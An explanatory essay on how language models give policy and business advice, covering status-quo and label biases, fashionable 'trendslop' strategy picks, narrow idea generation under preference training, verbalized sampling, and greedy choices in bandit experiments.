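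With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 91 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The wording of the answer accounted for 70 of these points and its position on the page for 21, though the estimate is based on fewer complete sets of answers than planned. When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", the model had no clear tendency to reject proposals. Letting it reason before answering removed most of the effect.

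Some of the newest models had a different problem. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased on ordinary yes/no questions, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, by 42 points. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same, less strongly. A model like this would lean towards adopting the turbine pause when asked whether to adopt it, and towards repealing it when asked whether to repeal it. The Waterloo researchers found the opposite pattern.

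Yet they tested two newer models from 2026 and found the same preference for existing plans as in the original six. Both results may be correct. Huang's models had to pick a label, and the effects were strongest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, they chose a clear option in 97.5% of cases, and two other models that classified the answers agreed 99.3% of the time. The written decisions closely matched the models' numerical ratings of each option. A preference that appears in written advice is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of answer labels.

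Huang did not measure omission bias, because the two courses of action in each dilemma did not consistently correspond to acting and doing nothing. So for the newest models there is good evidence about how they answer yes/no questions, some evidence that they favour existing plans, and very little on whether they still prefer inaction.

### When keeping the existing plan is reasonable

A defender of the chatbots could reply that it matters whether a plan is already in place. Switching takes money and effort, and if a policy has lasted, that can be evidence in its favour. People may also have relied on the plan, for example by signing contracts that assume the turbines will stop on certain nights. Two questions that differ only in whether the plan is already in place may therefore deserve different answers.

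The range of trade-offs makes it possible to estimate how large the costs of switching would have to be. Let *B* be what the protection of birds is worth, *a* the cost of introducing the pause and *r* the cost of repealing it, all measured as a percentage of the turbines' emissions savings. A sensible adviser backs a new pause if it reduces those savings by less than *B* − *a*, and keeps an existing one if it reduces them by less than *B* + *r*. If the limits are 34% and 70%, as in the simple interpretation above, then

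$$(B+r)-(B-a)=a+r=70-34=36$$

Introducing and repealing the pause would together have to do as much harm as losing 36% of the emissions savings. That seems far too much for a measure that needs little more than a forecast of bird movements and an instruction to the operators. But the average also covers plans on other topics, some of which may be harder to reverse.

Switching costs therefore explain only part of the gap. The evidence from the existing plan's survival would have to explain the rest, and it is harder to quantify. Suppose a staffer reports that the existing pause loses 60% of the emissions savings. A chatbot might reasonably infer that officials who accepted such a loss knew of some exceptional benefit, perhaps to a rare species on the migration route. It has no reason to infer this about a new proposal. But as with the city's voucher, lobbying could also explain why the policy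 has lasted.

An experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) removed these reasons by telling models explicitly that chance had decided which option was the status quo or the default, and that switching was free. Several of the average effects were then small, although the models still responded strongly to informed advice. As the paper notes, failing to confirm an effect does not prove there is none, and its questions differed from the Waterloo ones. Still, we would expect this result if models often infer an option's quality from the fact that it is already in place. Some of the 36-point gap may therefore reflect this inference rather than bias.

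*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more broadly that people rely on mental shortcuts because they often work, so whether to remove a bias from a model could depend on how well the model performs in the world. That standard is fair, but it can't be applied to the Waterloo dilemmas because nobody knows which of the recommended policies would have turned out well.

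Wynes says that it might be very good for AI to favour the status quo in areas such as proven medical advice. A doctor has reason to prefer a treatment proven in trials, whether or not the local hospital already uses it. The existing turbine pause came with no such evidence, yet the chatbots favoured it.

### New to the user, but tried elsewhere

Neither experiment varied whether anyone had ever tried an option. The Dutch government paused some offshore wind turbines for migrating birds in 2023, so a chatbot that rejected the pause as a new plan was rejecting something new to the staffer's government but already tried elsewhere. People have also long helped roommates and reported misconduct at work.

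The existing plans had not necessarily been tested either. For example, a pause that a government introduced last week is existing policy but has no results yet. The 70% figure may reflect an assumption that existing plans have a track record, or a preference for existing plans that would apply equally to one introduced last week.

The experiments still matter for untried options, because such an option is always new to the government considering it and usually requires action. If the housing office asks whether to replace its voucher with rent insurance, any preference for existing plans or for inaction will count against the insurance. Both preferences would also have counted against leave for fathers in Canada, even though Norway had already tried it. An adviser with these biases would make it harder to replace an existing policy with any alternative, tried or untried.

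Favouring existing plans or inaction is a different fault from underweighting untried options, and it has different consequences. Suppose the city's voucher law has expired and the office must choose between two new schemes, rent insurance, which is untried, and one that has worked well in another city. Both are new to this city and both require action, so neither bias favours one over the other. Demanding more of rent insurance than its thinner evidence justified would be a sign that an adviser underweights untried options. The turbine questions and the moral dilemmas don't include such a comparison.

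## Business strategy: a case where models favour fashionable options

Companies also ask chatbots for advice, and the answers on business strategy sound far from conservative. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave seven leading language models seven either-or choices. On most of the choices, the models nearly always picked the option that management writers praise, regardless of the company. Romasanta and colleagues call such advice "trendslop".

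This result and the Waterloo finding that chatbots favour existing plans could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A model may recommend innovation because business writers recommend it, in which case it is following precedent, just as it would be if it recommended the city's voucher.

### Seven either-or choices

University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the choices and the main results.

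| Choice | Meaning | What the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation or commodification | Sell something distinctive, or a standard product cheaply | Differentiation, almost always |
| Augmentation or automation | Use technology to help staff, or to replace them | Augmentation, almost always |
| Long term or short term | Invest for later, or for results now | Long term, almost always |
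| Collaboration or competition | Work with other firms, or try to beat them | Collaboration |
| Decentralisation or centralisation | Let units decide, or head office | Decentralisation |
| Radical or incremental innovation | Attempt a leap, or improve in steps | Incremental |
| Exploration or exploitation | Pursue new markets and technologies, or make more of existing ones | Depended on the model |

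In management writing, "exploration" means pursuing something new, whether or not the firm aims to learn from it. ChatGPT tended to favour exploration, while other models leaned towards exploitation. General conservatism would not produce this mixture, nor would a general preference for novelty, because the models preferred incremental improvement to radical change.

They also favoured the long term when a firm might have needed short-term measures to survive, as a builder with six weeks of cash left would.

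Yet nobody has checked whether the favoured strategies would have turned out worse than the alternatives. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, explains that Romasanta and colleagues expected varied answers if the models were considering each company's situation. But the answers should vary only if the descriptions contained enough detail to change the right answer. If distinctive products suit most firms, a model that knows little about a firm should nearly always recommend them. A human consultant would ask about costs, rivals and cash before recommending a different strategy.

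The wording of a pair may also have favoured one side. Few executives would set out to "commodify" their product, but many try to be the cheapest producer, which the strategy scholar Michael Porter treated as a legitimate strategy, cost leadership.

### Prompts, option order and company context

Romasanta and colleagues also tested whether better prompts would change the advice. They reversed the order of the options, asked for pros and cons, offered simulated rewards for accuracy and described the company in detail. *Harvard Research Says AI Business Strategy Is "Trendslop"*, a summary by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, reports that they ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT-5 and that the favoured answers fell in frequency by less than 2%. But *Ingest*, an online commentary on their article, reports that changing the order of the options was enough to shift the answers substantially.

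These accounts conflict if they describe all seven choices, but the same order effect can be large for one choice and tiny for another. Columbia Business School reports that in a separate experiment, models chose the first option 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model. This is equivalent to multiplying an option's odds of being chosen by about 1.7 when it comes first and dividing them by 1.7 when it comes second. Suppose the effect is equally strong in strategy questions.

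| Preference without any order effect | Chosen when listed first | Chosen when listed second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 37% | 26 points |
| 90% | 94% | 84% | 10 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 1 point |

We would therefore expect a shift of under 2% on choices where the models are almost unanimous, such as differentiation. On a closer choice, such as exploration versus exploitation, the order of the options could determine the answer. An evaluator should ask each question in both orders and average the results. When the Columbia researchers averaged over randomised prompts, the preference for the first option almost disappeared.

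However, the direction of the order effect may depend on how good the options are. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing résumés and colours favoured the first option when all the options were good and later ones when quality was lower. A model advising a company might therefore favour the first of two promising markets but the second of two unattractive rescue plans.

Describing the company changed the recommendations by about 11% on average, according to the newsletter *Weekly AI Marketing Brief* from AI Marketing Insights. Even with an average this small, the advice on individual choices can change a lot. If the description completely reversed the advice on one of the seven choices and had no effect on the other six, the average shift would be 14 percentage points.

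In one small replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, details about the organisation did completely reverse GPT-4o's advice. The paper reports 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the choices, using three kinds of prompt. GPT-4o gave a direct answer in 98% of runs when it had these details, compared with 72% for a generic company. If the runs were evenly divided, each combination of model, choice and prompt had only ten, so the percentages are rough. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) also found that describing a firm's culture substantially changed models' answers about sustainability, especially on the long term versus the short term.

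The claim that models give the same advice "regardless of context" is therefore too strong. Models seem to have a default answer that some descriptions can change, but whether it changes in the right cases is unknown.

### Fashionable and untried are different

A fashionable option is one that people currently praise, whether or not anyone has tried it. The advice to "differentiate" doesn't specify an action, so a bakery could follow it by selling sourdough, as thousands of bakeries already do, or by doing something no bakery has attempted.

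The housing office could run into the same problem. Suppose it asks for an innovative policy and gets one of these replies.

| Recommendation | What the city would actually do | Fashionable label? | Untried action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A digital-first tenant experience platform" | Put the voucher application online | Yes | No |
| "A collaborative income-resilience ecosystem" | Introduce rent insurance | Yes | Yes |
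| "A monthly charge, with payments after dismissal" | Introduce rent insurance | No | Yes |
| "Continue current payments" | Keep the voucher | No | No |

An adviser that recommends the "platform" is recommending a familiar action under a new name. If it recommends the "ecosystem" but rejects the "monthly charge", it is responding to the label, because both terms describe the same policy. Neither result shows how it treats untried options.

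Romasanta and colleagues think labels explain their results. Business writing uses words such as "collaboration" approvingly and "hierarchy" disapprovingly, and a model trained on it picks up the associations. Alonso (2026) offers some support. He had 42 models choose between pairs of ordinary words with nothing at stake, presenting each pair in both orders. They chose "sweet" over "bitter" 91% of the time and "fast" over "slow" 87% of the time. Connotation alone can evidently produce a lopsided preference, though choosing a word is very different from advising a company.

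*Ingest* points out that later training could also be responsible. An assistant trained to sound helpful and humane may avoid recommending that a firm replace its staff, even if the training text was evenly divided. Testing the explanation would require describing the same action in both flattering and unflattering words, which the seven choices do not do.

Fashionable advice is a particular problem in business because if every firm in an industry gets the same specific plan from its chatbot, the plan gives none of them an advantage. In a 1991 paper, the management scholar Jay Barney defined competitive advantage as coming from a valuable strategy that no current or potential competitor is also carrying out. *Mean Articulation Machines* adds that mining text will not necessarily reveal the next breakthrough, even though people describe breakthroughs in text. Governments have less reason to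 worry about adopting the same plan as others, since a city loses nothing if its neighbour also runs a good voucher scheme.

### What models do with a research budget

The *Harvard Business Review* article compares a language model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) compared models with actual MBA students using Back Bay Battery, a teaching simulation in which players run a battery company for up to eight simulated years. At first, about 80% of revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from a newer technology, the supercapacitor. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget that is too small to cover everything. Research on supercapacitors takes years to pay off, if it ever does. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the established battery.

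Business schools use this simulation widely, so a model's training data might include advice on how to win it. Allen and McDonald asked six models to explain the simulation and how to win. Four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. The researchers therefore rewrote the briefing and changed the names, calling the company EnergyCo and the supercapacitor the Quantum Storage Cell. When asked about the EnergyCo simulation, none of the six models could give relevant advice.

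If the names had stayed the same, a model could have invested in the new technology simply because the teaching notes recommend it. An observer would have mistaken the standard answer to a well-known exercise for a bold bet.

With the new names, several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, scored above the average score of 249 students. Later models that did better on most other tests, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below it. GPT-5 made high profits but invested little in the new technology. In one explanation it wrote, "Pause all QSC [Quantum Storage Cell] R&D due to long lead times".

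In the either-or questions, ChatGPT leaned towards exploration and models almost always favoured the long term. But when GPT-5 had to divide a budget, it favoured the existing business and objected that the new technology would take too long. It gave the technology no more money even when the name included "quantum". The two teams used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is still a good reason to judge an adviser by how it would spend the money rather than by the strategy it endorses.

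It is less certain whether GPT-5 gave the supercapacitor too little weight, because the instructions did not name a goal. A company that ignores the new technology can still make strong total profits over the eight years, although it usually ends up weaker than it began. Allen and McDonald's score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year, so it penalised a model that aimed only for profit. The students also had an advantage because their course covered how new technologies displace old ones.

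Allen and McDonald tested the first of these explanations by telling the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5 did slightly better, but still worse than the older models had done without that instruction, so misunderstanding the goal probably doesn't explain the whole result. o3-mini, which had done well without the instruction, now invested too much in the new technology and was fired early in the simulation for its losses.

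The supercapacitor was already on sale, so it was not an untried option. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) comes closer to testing one. It asked models to recommend products when an invented brand with no history competed against a real brand with identical specifications. The models generally chose the real brand. Adding claims of clinical trials or customer testimonials to the invented brand's description stopped the models favouring the real brand in 50 to 73% of trials, compared with only 10 to 13% for sales pressure, such as a warning about limited stock.

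Some preference for the known brand is reasonable, because specifications do not show how reliable a product is. But these models responded far more to a fabricated track record than to a sales pitch. An adviser like this would favour a rent insurance proposal with invented results over an honest one, which would have no results to cite.

### Recommending both options

When Romasanta and colleagues let the models answer freely, they often recommended both options at once, such as differentiation together with low costs. According to Rogelberg, ChatGPT sometimes did so even when asked for only one. Romasanta and colleagues warn against these hybrids. Porter argued that a firm pursuing both strategies gets "stuck in the middle", because a distinctive product and a cheap one require different staff, suppliers and spending.

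But a hybrid can be the best answer. In the battery simulation, players usually scored highest when they protected the established business while making modest early investments in the new technology. Those who spread their money over too many projects did badly. The minimax regret choice for the city was likewise to split households between insurance and the voucher.

Recommending both makes sense when the city can divide its tenants between the schemes and each part is large enough to work. It makes less sense when one option undermines the other or neither gets enough money. An adviser that recommends a hybrid should therefore specify the split. Otherwise, a city advised to "keep the voucher while exploring innovative alternatives" could spend its whole budget on the voucher and try no alternatives.

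## Open requests for ideas: what models propose unprompted

Before a city can divide its budget between the voucher and a new option, it has to think of one. In most of the tests so far, researchers supplied the options, so a model that would never have suggested rent insurance could still choose it. When an official asks for ideas, an option that the model leaves out gets no weight, and the official may never learn that it was possible.

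### Climate, social security and homelessness

In a study published in *Environmental Research Letters* in 2025, Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and colleagues asked four chatbots the same open questions about nine environmental challenges. The questions covered issues, causes, consequences and solutions, van der Ven explains in *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* The chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions over radical ones, according to Environmental Health News' *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*. They also emphasised what governments should do, played down the role of businesses and investors, and largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge. Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* lists the models as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude-Instant and Claude 2, all now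 several years old, and reports that the newer versions were as biased as the older ones.

An incremental measure can still be untried, though. A small change to a fuel tax could take a form that no country has used, while ending coal power is radical but has a precedent, since Britain closed its last coal power station in 2024. The neglect of local knowledge is more revealing, because many local practices, like the village's water-sharing rule in the first section's table, have been in use for generations but appear in few documents. If that is why the chatbots left them out, their proposals depended on how much had been written about an option rather than on its track record.

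Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, found much more ambitious proposals from at least one model. They removed the policy recommendations from ten papers in the *Chinese Social Security Review* and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write new ones based on the remaining text. Three experts then ranked both models' recommendations and the originals without knowing which was which. DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o came last on nine. The experts described DeepSeek-R1's proposals as more systematic and innovative than those in the original papers, but also more expensive, riskier and harder to carry out. GPT-4o's proposals tended to be vague. For example, it suggested promoting filial piety to improve care for disabled elderly people, whereas the original paper proposed paid leave for carers.

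"Innovative" may only have meant new to China. In the case Ke and colleagues describe most fully, on insurance for delivery riders, DeepSeek-R1 cited a European Union directive on platform work and Germany's rules for low-paid "mini-jobs", and suggested extending a scheme from two Chinese provinces to the whole country. These precedents are useful, but citing them doesn't show that the model would propose something without a precedent. The ranking may also have favored the models, because the team disguised the human recommendations by having DeepSeek-R1 condense them into bullet points. People checked that the meaning had survived, but condensing removes detail, and detail was one of DeepSeek-R1's main advantages.

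In *What Would an LLM Do?*, a study of homelessness policy, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) compiled 170 scenarios with four possible policies each. GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all of them, so they show which options it lists as well as which it picks. In a scenario about an open-air drug scene in Johannesburg, a local expert preferred the more familiar option, a surge of "broken windows" policing, which cracks down on minor disorder. GPT-4.1 ranked that last and chose a supervised consumption site, where people take drugs with trained staff present, on the grounds that it "saves most lives".

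Such a site would probably have been new to Johannesburg, so GPT-4.1 was not simply favouring local practice. But the option had already been tried and written about at length. Bern opened one in 1986, and researchers have studied them for decades. In other scenarios, the model's emphasis on immediate safety led to more modest choices. For people living in their cars in South Bend, Indiana, the expert favoured grants to help them move into stable housing, while GPT-4.1 favoured a monitored car park. Neither answer is clearly right, and two experts who ranked the same set of general scenarios agreed on the best policy only 40% of the time.

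Models depart even further from current policy when asked to divide a country's whole social budget. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. European countries spend 40 to 45% of such budgets on pensions, but the models gave pensions an average of about 15%. They gave housing about four times its actual share. A model that knew the current budget and favoured the status quo would have stayed closer to the actual shares.

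These budgets should not be called bold, however, because splitting the money evenly among the twelve areas would cut pensions and raise housing in much the same way, without any judgement about either. An even split gives each area 8.3%. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8%, and four times the usual housing share of 1 to 3% is also roughly 8%. The request also mentioned a housing crisis in Spain and housing shortages in German cities but did not state how much each area currently received.

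### Ideas made by combining other ideas

DeepSeek-R1's plan for delivery riders combined existing schemes. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, measured how often more recent models do something similar in science. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave the earlier works' titles and abstracts to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new research idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and model ideas by the kind of gap they aimed to fill and the kind of method they used.

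About 12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate areas of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Merging existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models'. These differences can't be seen by reading one idea at a time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas even scored slightly higher than the human ones for identifying a precise obstacle.

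The task may explain part of the difference. The models had to find gaps across the papers supplied, which encourages connecting those papers, while the human researchers could start from a failed experiment or a conversation. But the difference is large and appeared in every model family that Chen and colleagues tested.

Combining published schemes can produce an untried option. Rent insurance, for example, joins unemployment insurance and help with rent. But combining schemes is less likely to produce options that begin with an observation nobody has written down. A caseworker might notice that tenants miss court dates because the notices look like advertising, and suggest redesigning the envelope. A model that only recombines published schemes would have no basis for suggesting this.

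### Why common proposals come up first

Imitation is the simplest explanation, since a base model tends to make the proposals that people have written about most. Suppose the housing office asks a base model for one idea, and it suggests the voucher 90 times as often as rent insurance. That ratio depends on what people have written and on the request, not on which scheme would keep more tenants housed. Asking for something that no city has tried would make the model more likely to suggest insurance, although it might offer an old scheme and describe it as new.

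Fine-tuning could correct the imbalance if raters preferred insurance. But developers often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, much as the designers of a sepsis program can penalise it for departing from doctors' habits. Developers do this because the program that predicts raters' preferences is unreliable on unusual text. Without a penalty, training would push the model towards answers whose predicted scores are far too high.

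Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, π(*y*) its probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward, meaning the predicted score. Training looks for the π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

This has the same form as the penalty for departing from doctors' habits, with β as the price of moving away from the starting model. The probabilities must add up to 1, so making one answer likelier makes others less likely. At the best π, no such shift can help, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same for every answer:

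$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\beta=\text{constant}$$

Solving for π(*y*) gives the same kind of rule as in the sepsis case:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose insurance has a reward advantage of 1 over the voucher, and β is 0.5. The odds in favour of the voucher are then

$$90\times e^{-1/0.5}=90\times 0.135\approx 12$$

Training has raised the share of answers that suggest insurance from 1.1% to about 7.6%, but answers are still 12 times as likely to suggest the voucher, even though its reward is lower. For the two to come up equally often, the reward for insurance would have to exceed the reward for the voucher by 0.5 × ln 90, or 2.25.

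In Bradley–Terry, the standard model of raters' choices, a reward advantage of 1 means that raters prefer an answer 73% of the time, and an advantage of 2.25 means that they prefer it 90% of the time. So raters would have to prefer insurance to the voucher 90% of the time for the trained model to suggest the two equally often. This is a kind of required premium, but for being mentioned rather than recommended.

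| Price of moving, β | Odds when insurance has an advantage of 1 | Advantage needed for equal odds | Raters who must prefer insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 245 to 1 for insurance | 0.45 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 12 to 1 for the voucher | 2.25 | 90% |
| 1 | 33 to 1 for the voucher | 4.50 | 99% |

The result depends heavily on β. When β is 0.1, the trained model hardly ever suggests the voucher. Real training only approximates this formula, and we can't say which row a commercial model resembles without knowing its settings. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so a large enough reward could in principle make any proposal likely. No reward could do this for the sepsis treatment that doctors never gave, because its starting probability was exactly zero.

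The penalty alone doesn't make a model more conventional than it was to begin with. If raters liked both schemes equally, the odds would stay at 90 to 1. For the odds to get worse, the raters themselves must favour familiar answers, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters' reward as

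$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real usefulness and α is the extra credit for being typical. Substituting this into the earlier result gives

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Any positive α raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more dominant. With an invented α of 0.1 and β still at 0.5, the power is 1.2. If the voucher and insurance are equally useful, the odds for the voucher are 221 to 1 instead of 90 to 1. If insurance is better by 1, they are 30 to 1 instead of 12 to 1.

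To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used a public set of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had equal correctness scores, then measured how probable each answer was according to a base model. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the more probable answers. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

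This is good evidence of a preference for typical text, but 0.57 can't go directly into the calculation above, because the researchers measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Part of α may also be a reward for clarity, since the clearer of two equally correct answers may be both more probable and more helpful. Typical wording is also different from a typical proposal. A model could describe rent insurance in the plainest language and lose little from the raters' preference for familiar text.

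Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models show mode collapse, giving the same few answers when many would do, while others vary more than the data they should match. It also reports that training on examples can bring both kinds of model closer to the right level of variety. Narrowing is best documented for training on people's preferences, the stage the formula describes.

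### Asking for several answers at once

If the trained model can still produce the less common proposals, a different request may bring them out. Zhang and colleagues suggest a method they call verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers and the probability of each, for instance five jokes about coffee with their probabilities.

A simple calculation shows why asking for a list can help. Suppose the model is 90 times as likely to propose the voucher as each of nine unusual schemes, one of which is rent insurance. If the housing office asks for one idea in each of five separate chats, it will usually get the voucher every time, and the chance that rent insurance comes up is 5%. If it asks for five different ideas in one chat, the voucher can take only one place. If the model fills the other four from the nine unusual schemes, the chance that rent insurance comes up is four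 in nine, or 44%.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on poems, stories and jokes, and scored out of 100 how much the answers differed from one another.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five, with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list. Having the model state probabilities added less, and it may add nothing in other settings. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, a plain request for all the answers at once.

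The person asking can also set an upper limit on the probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues asked for answers with a probability below 10%, 1% or 0.1%, the answers generally became more varied as the limit fell. A housing office could likewise ask for five schemes that an adviser would rarely suggest. The stated probabilities describe how often an answer would come up, not how likely it is to succeed, and a scheme may be rare because it is a bad idea.

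Developers can also widen the range of ideas models propose during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several methods. One, DivPO, selects training examples to keep answers that are rare but good. Another, CRPO, rewards novelty and surprise directly, along with usefulness. DivPO depends on being able to tell which rare answers are good. A rater can judge a joke at once, but has only a description to go on when judging a housing scheme that no city has tried.

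### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

In science, experts can carry out an idea in a few months, which makes it possible to test how far its description can be trusted. An earlier study by Si and colleagues compared experts' research ideas about language models with ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas covered areas such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. Reviewers who did not know the source judged the system's ideas significantly more novel.

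*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The result shows that a model can produce ideas that look new when it searches widely, but it doesn't show what the same model would propose if someone simply asked it for an idea.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the system's ideas and 19 of the experts'. The team assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and allowed changes to experimental details but not to the central method. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their findings. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

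| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Experts' ideas on paper | Experts' ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' on all four measures. Even their novelty score fell by a point. Reviewers of a written proposal have to guess how well it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results and hold it to a higher standard. This is a likelier explanation than poor execution, because reviewers rated the two groups of projects about equally for faithfulness to the original idea and code quality.

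The optimizer's curse may have contributed, because the system chose the ideas it ranked highest from thousands of candidates. If the features that raised an idea's ranking also impressed the human reviewers, their first scores would have been too high.

The experiment shows that a high score for novelty on paper is not evidence that an idea is worth carrying out. For most measures, an idea's score before it was carried out was only weakly related to its score afterwards. The experiment doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse than the experts'. The AI ideas had lower final scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects the differences could be due to chance when each idea counts once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also much weaker than today's models, whose ideas might hold up better.

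This matters for the Chinese social security study because its experts judged only written recommendations. DeepSeek-R1's first-place rankings are like the scores that the AI research ideas received before anyone tried them. The experts had already noticed high costs and likely resistance, problems that tend to grow when an agency has to find the money and staff.

The same applies to the housing office if a longer list brings up rent insurance. The office has gained an option it would otherwise have missed, but the scheme's originality is no reason to expect it to keep more households housed. The office still has to work out who would sign up and how a recession would affect the fund. If those answers look good enough, it then has to decide whether to run a trial in one district.

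## Repeated choices: whether language models try the unknown option

If the office runs a trial of rent insurance in one district, it will see the results and then choose again. Researchers study repeated choices like this with the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. An agent faces several machines with unknown payoffs, plays one each round and sees only what that machine pays. To collect as much as possible, it has to divide its rounds between the machine that has paid best so far and machines it knows less about.

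### Ten rounds with three machines

Suppose machine A pays a coin 20% of the time, B 50% and C 80%. An agent that doesn't know these odds tries the machines in order until one pays, then always plays whichever has the highest average payout so far.

| Round | Machine | Result | Agent's record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing | A: 0 of 1 |
| 2 | B | Coin | A: 0 of 1, B: 1 of 1 |
| 3 | B | Nothing | A: 0 of 1, B: 1 of 2 |
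| 4 | B | Coin | A: 0 of 1, B: 2 of 3 |
| 5 to 10 | B | Three coins in six rounds | A: 0 of 1, B: 5 of 9 |

B's average can never fall to zero, so the agent will play B forever. C has no average, so the agent never compares it with the others. The agent reads its evidence correctly, since B is better than A, but it loses an average of 0.6 coins in the first round and 0.3 in every later one. Under this strategy, called greedy, its total shortfall, or cumulative regret, averages 3.3 coins after ten rounds and 15.3 after fifty.

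A standard alternative, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, plays every machine once and then picks the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score}=\text{average payoff}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}}$$

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is how often the agent has played that machine. The second term is an exploration bonus, similar to the penalty in the sepsis formula but added instead of subtracted. UCB would have played C in round 3. With *c* = 1 and the record above, it would go back to A after round 10, because A scores 1.52 and B scores 1.06. A machine's bonus keeps growing while the machine goes unplayed, so UCB always returns to it eventually.

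### Greediness and frequency copying

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model played 64 ten-button bandits for 50 rounds each. When the models could reason before choosing, the smallest tried an average of four buttons and the other two tried 6.5. Without reasoning, all three tried about 2.5. They stopped trying new buttons after about ten of the 50 rounds.

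Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, a better method, then calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they were right, the model still usually played the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, and it played the button the calculations favoured only 21% of the time.

The smallest model tended simply to repeat the most frequent choice in its history. The researchers gave the models histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times, although it was the best of the ten only a tenth of the time. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the repeated button 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model chose it 14% of the time, close to the rate expected from random choice.

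This frequency copying is the purest form of following precedent, because it does not depend on the results of the earlier choices. It can be distinguished from greediness, which means choosing the option with the best results so far, by giving the model an invented history of choices and results.

| Button | Times played | Average payoff | Who picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 20 | 0.1 | An agent that copies the most frequent choice |
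| Red | 3 | 0.6 | A greedy agent |
| Blue | 0 | No record | An agent that explores |

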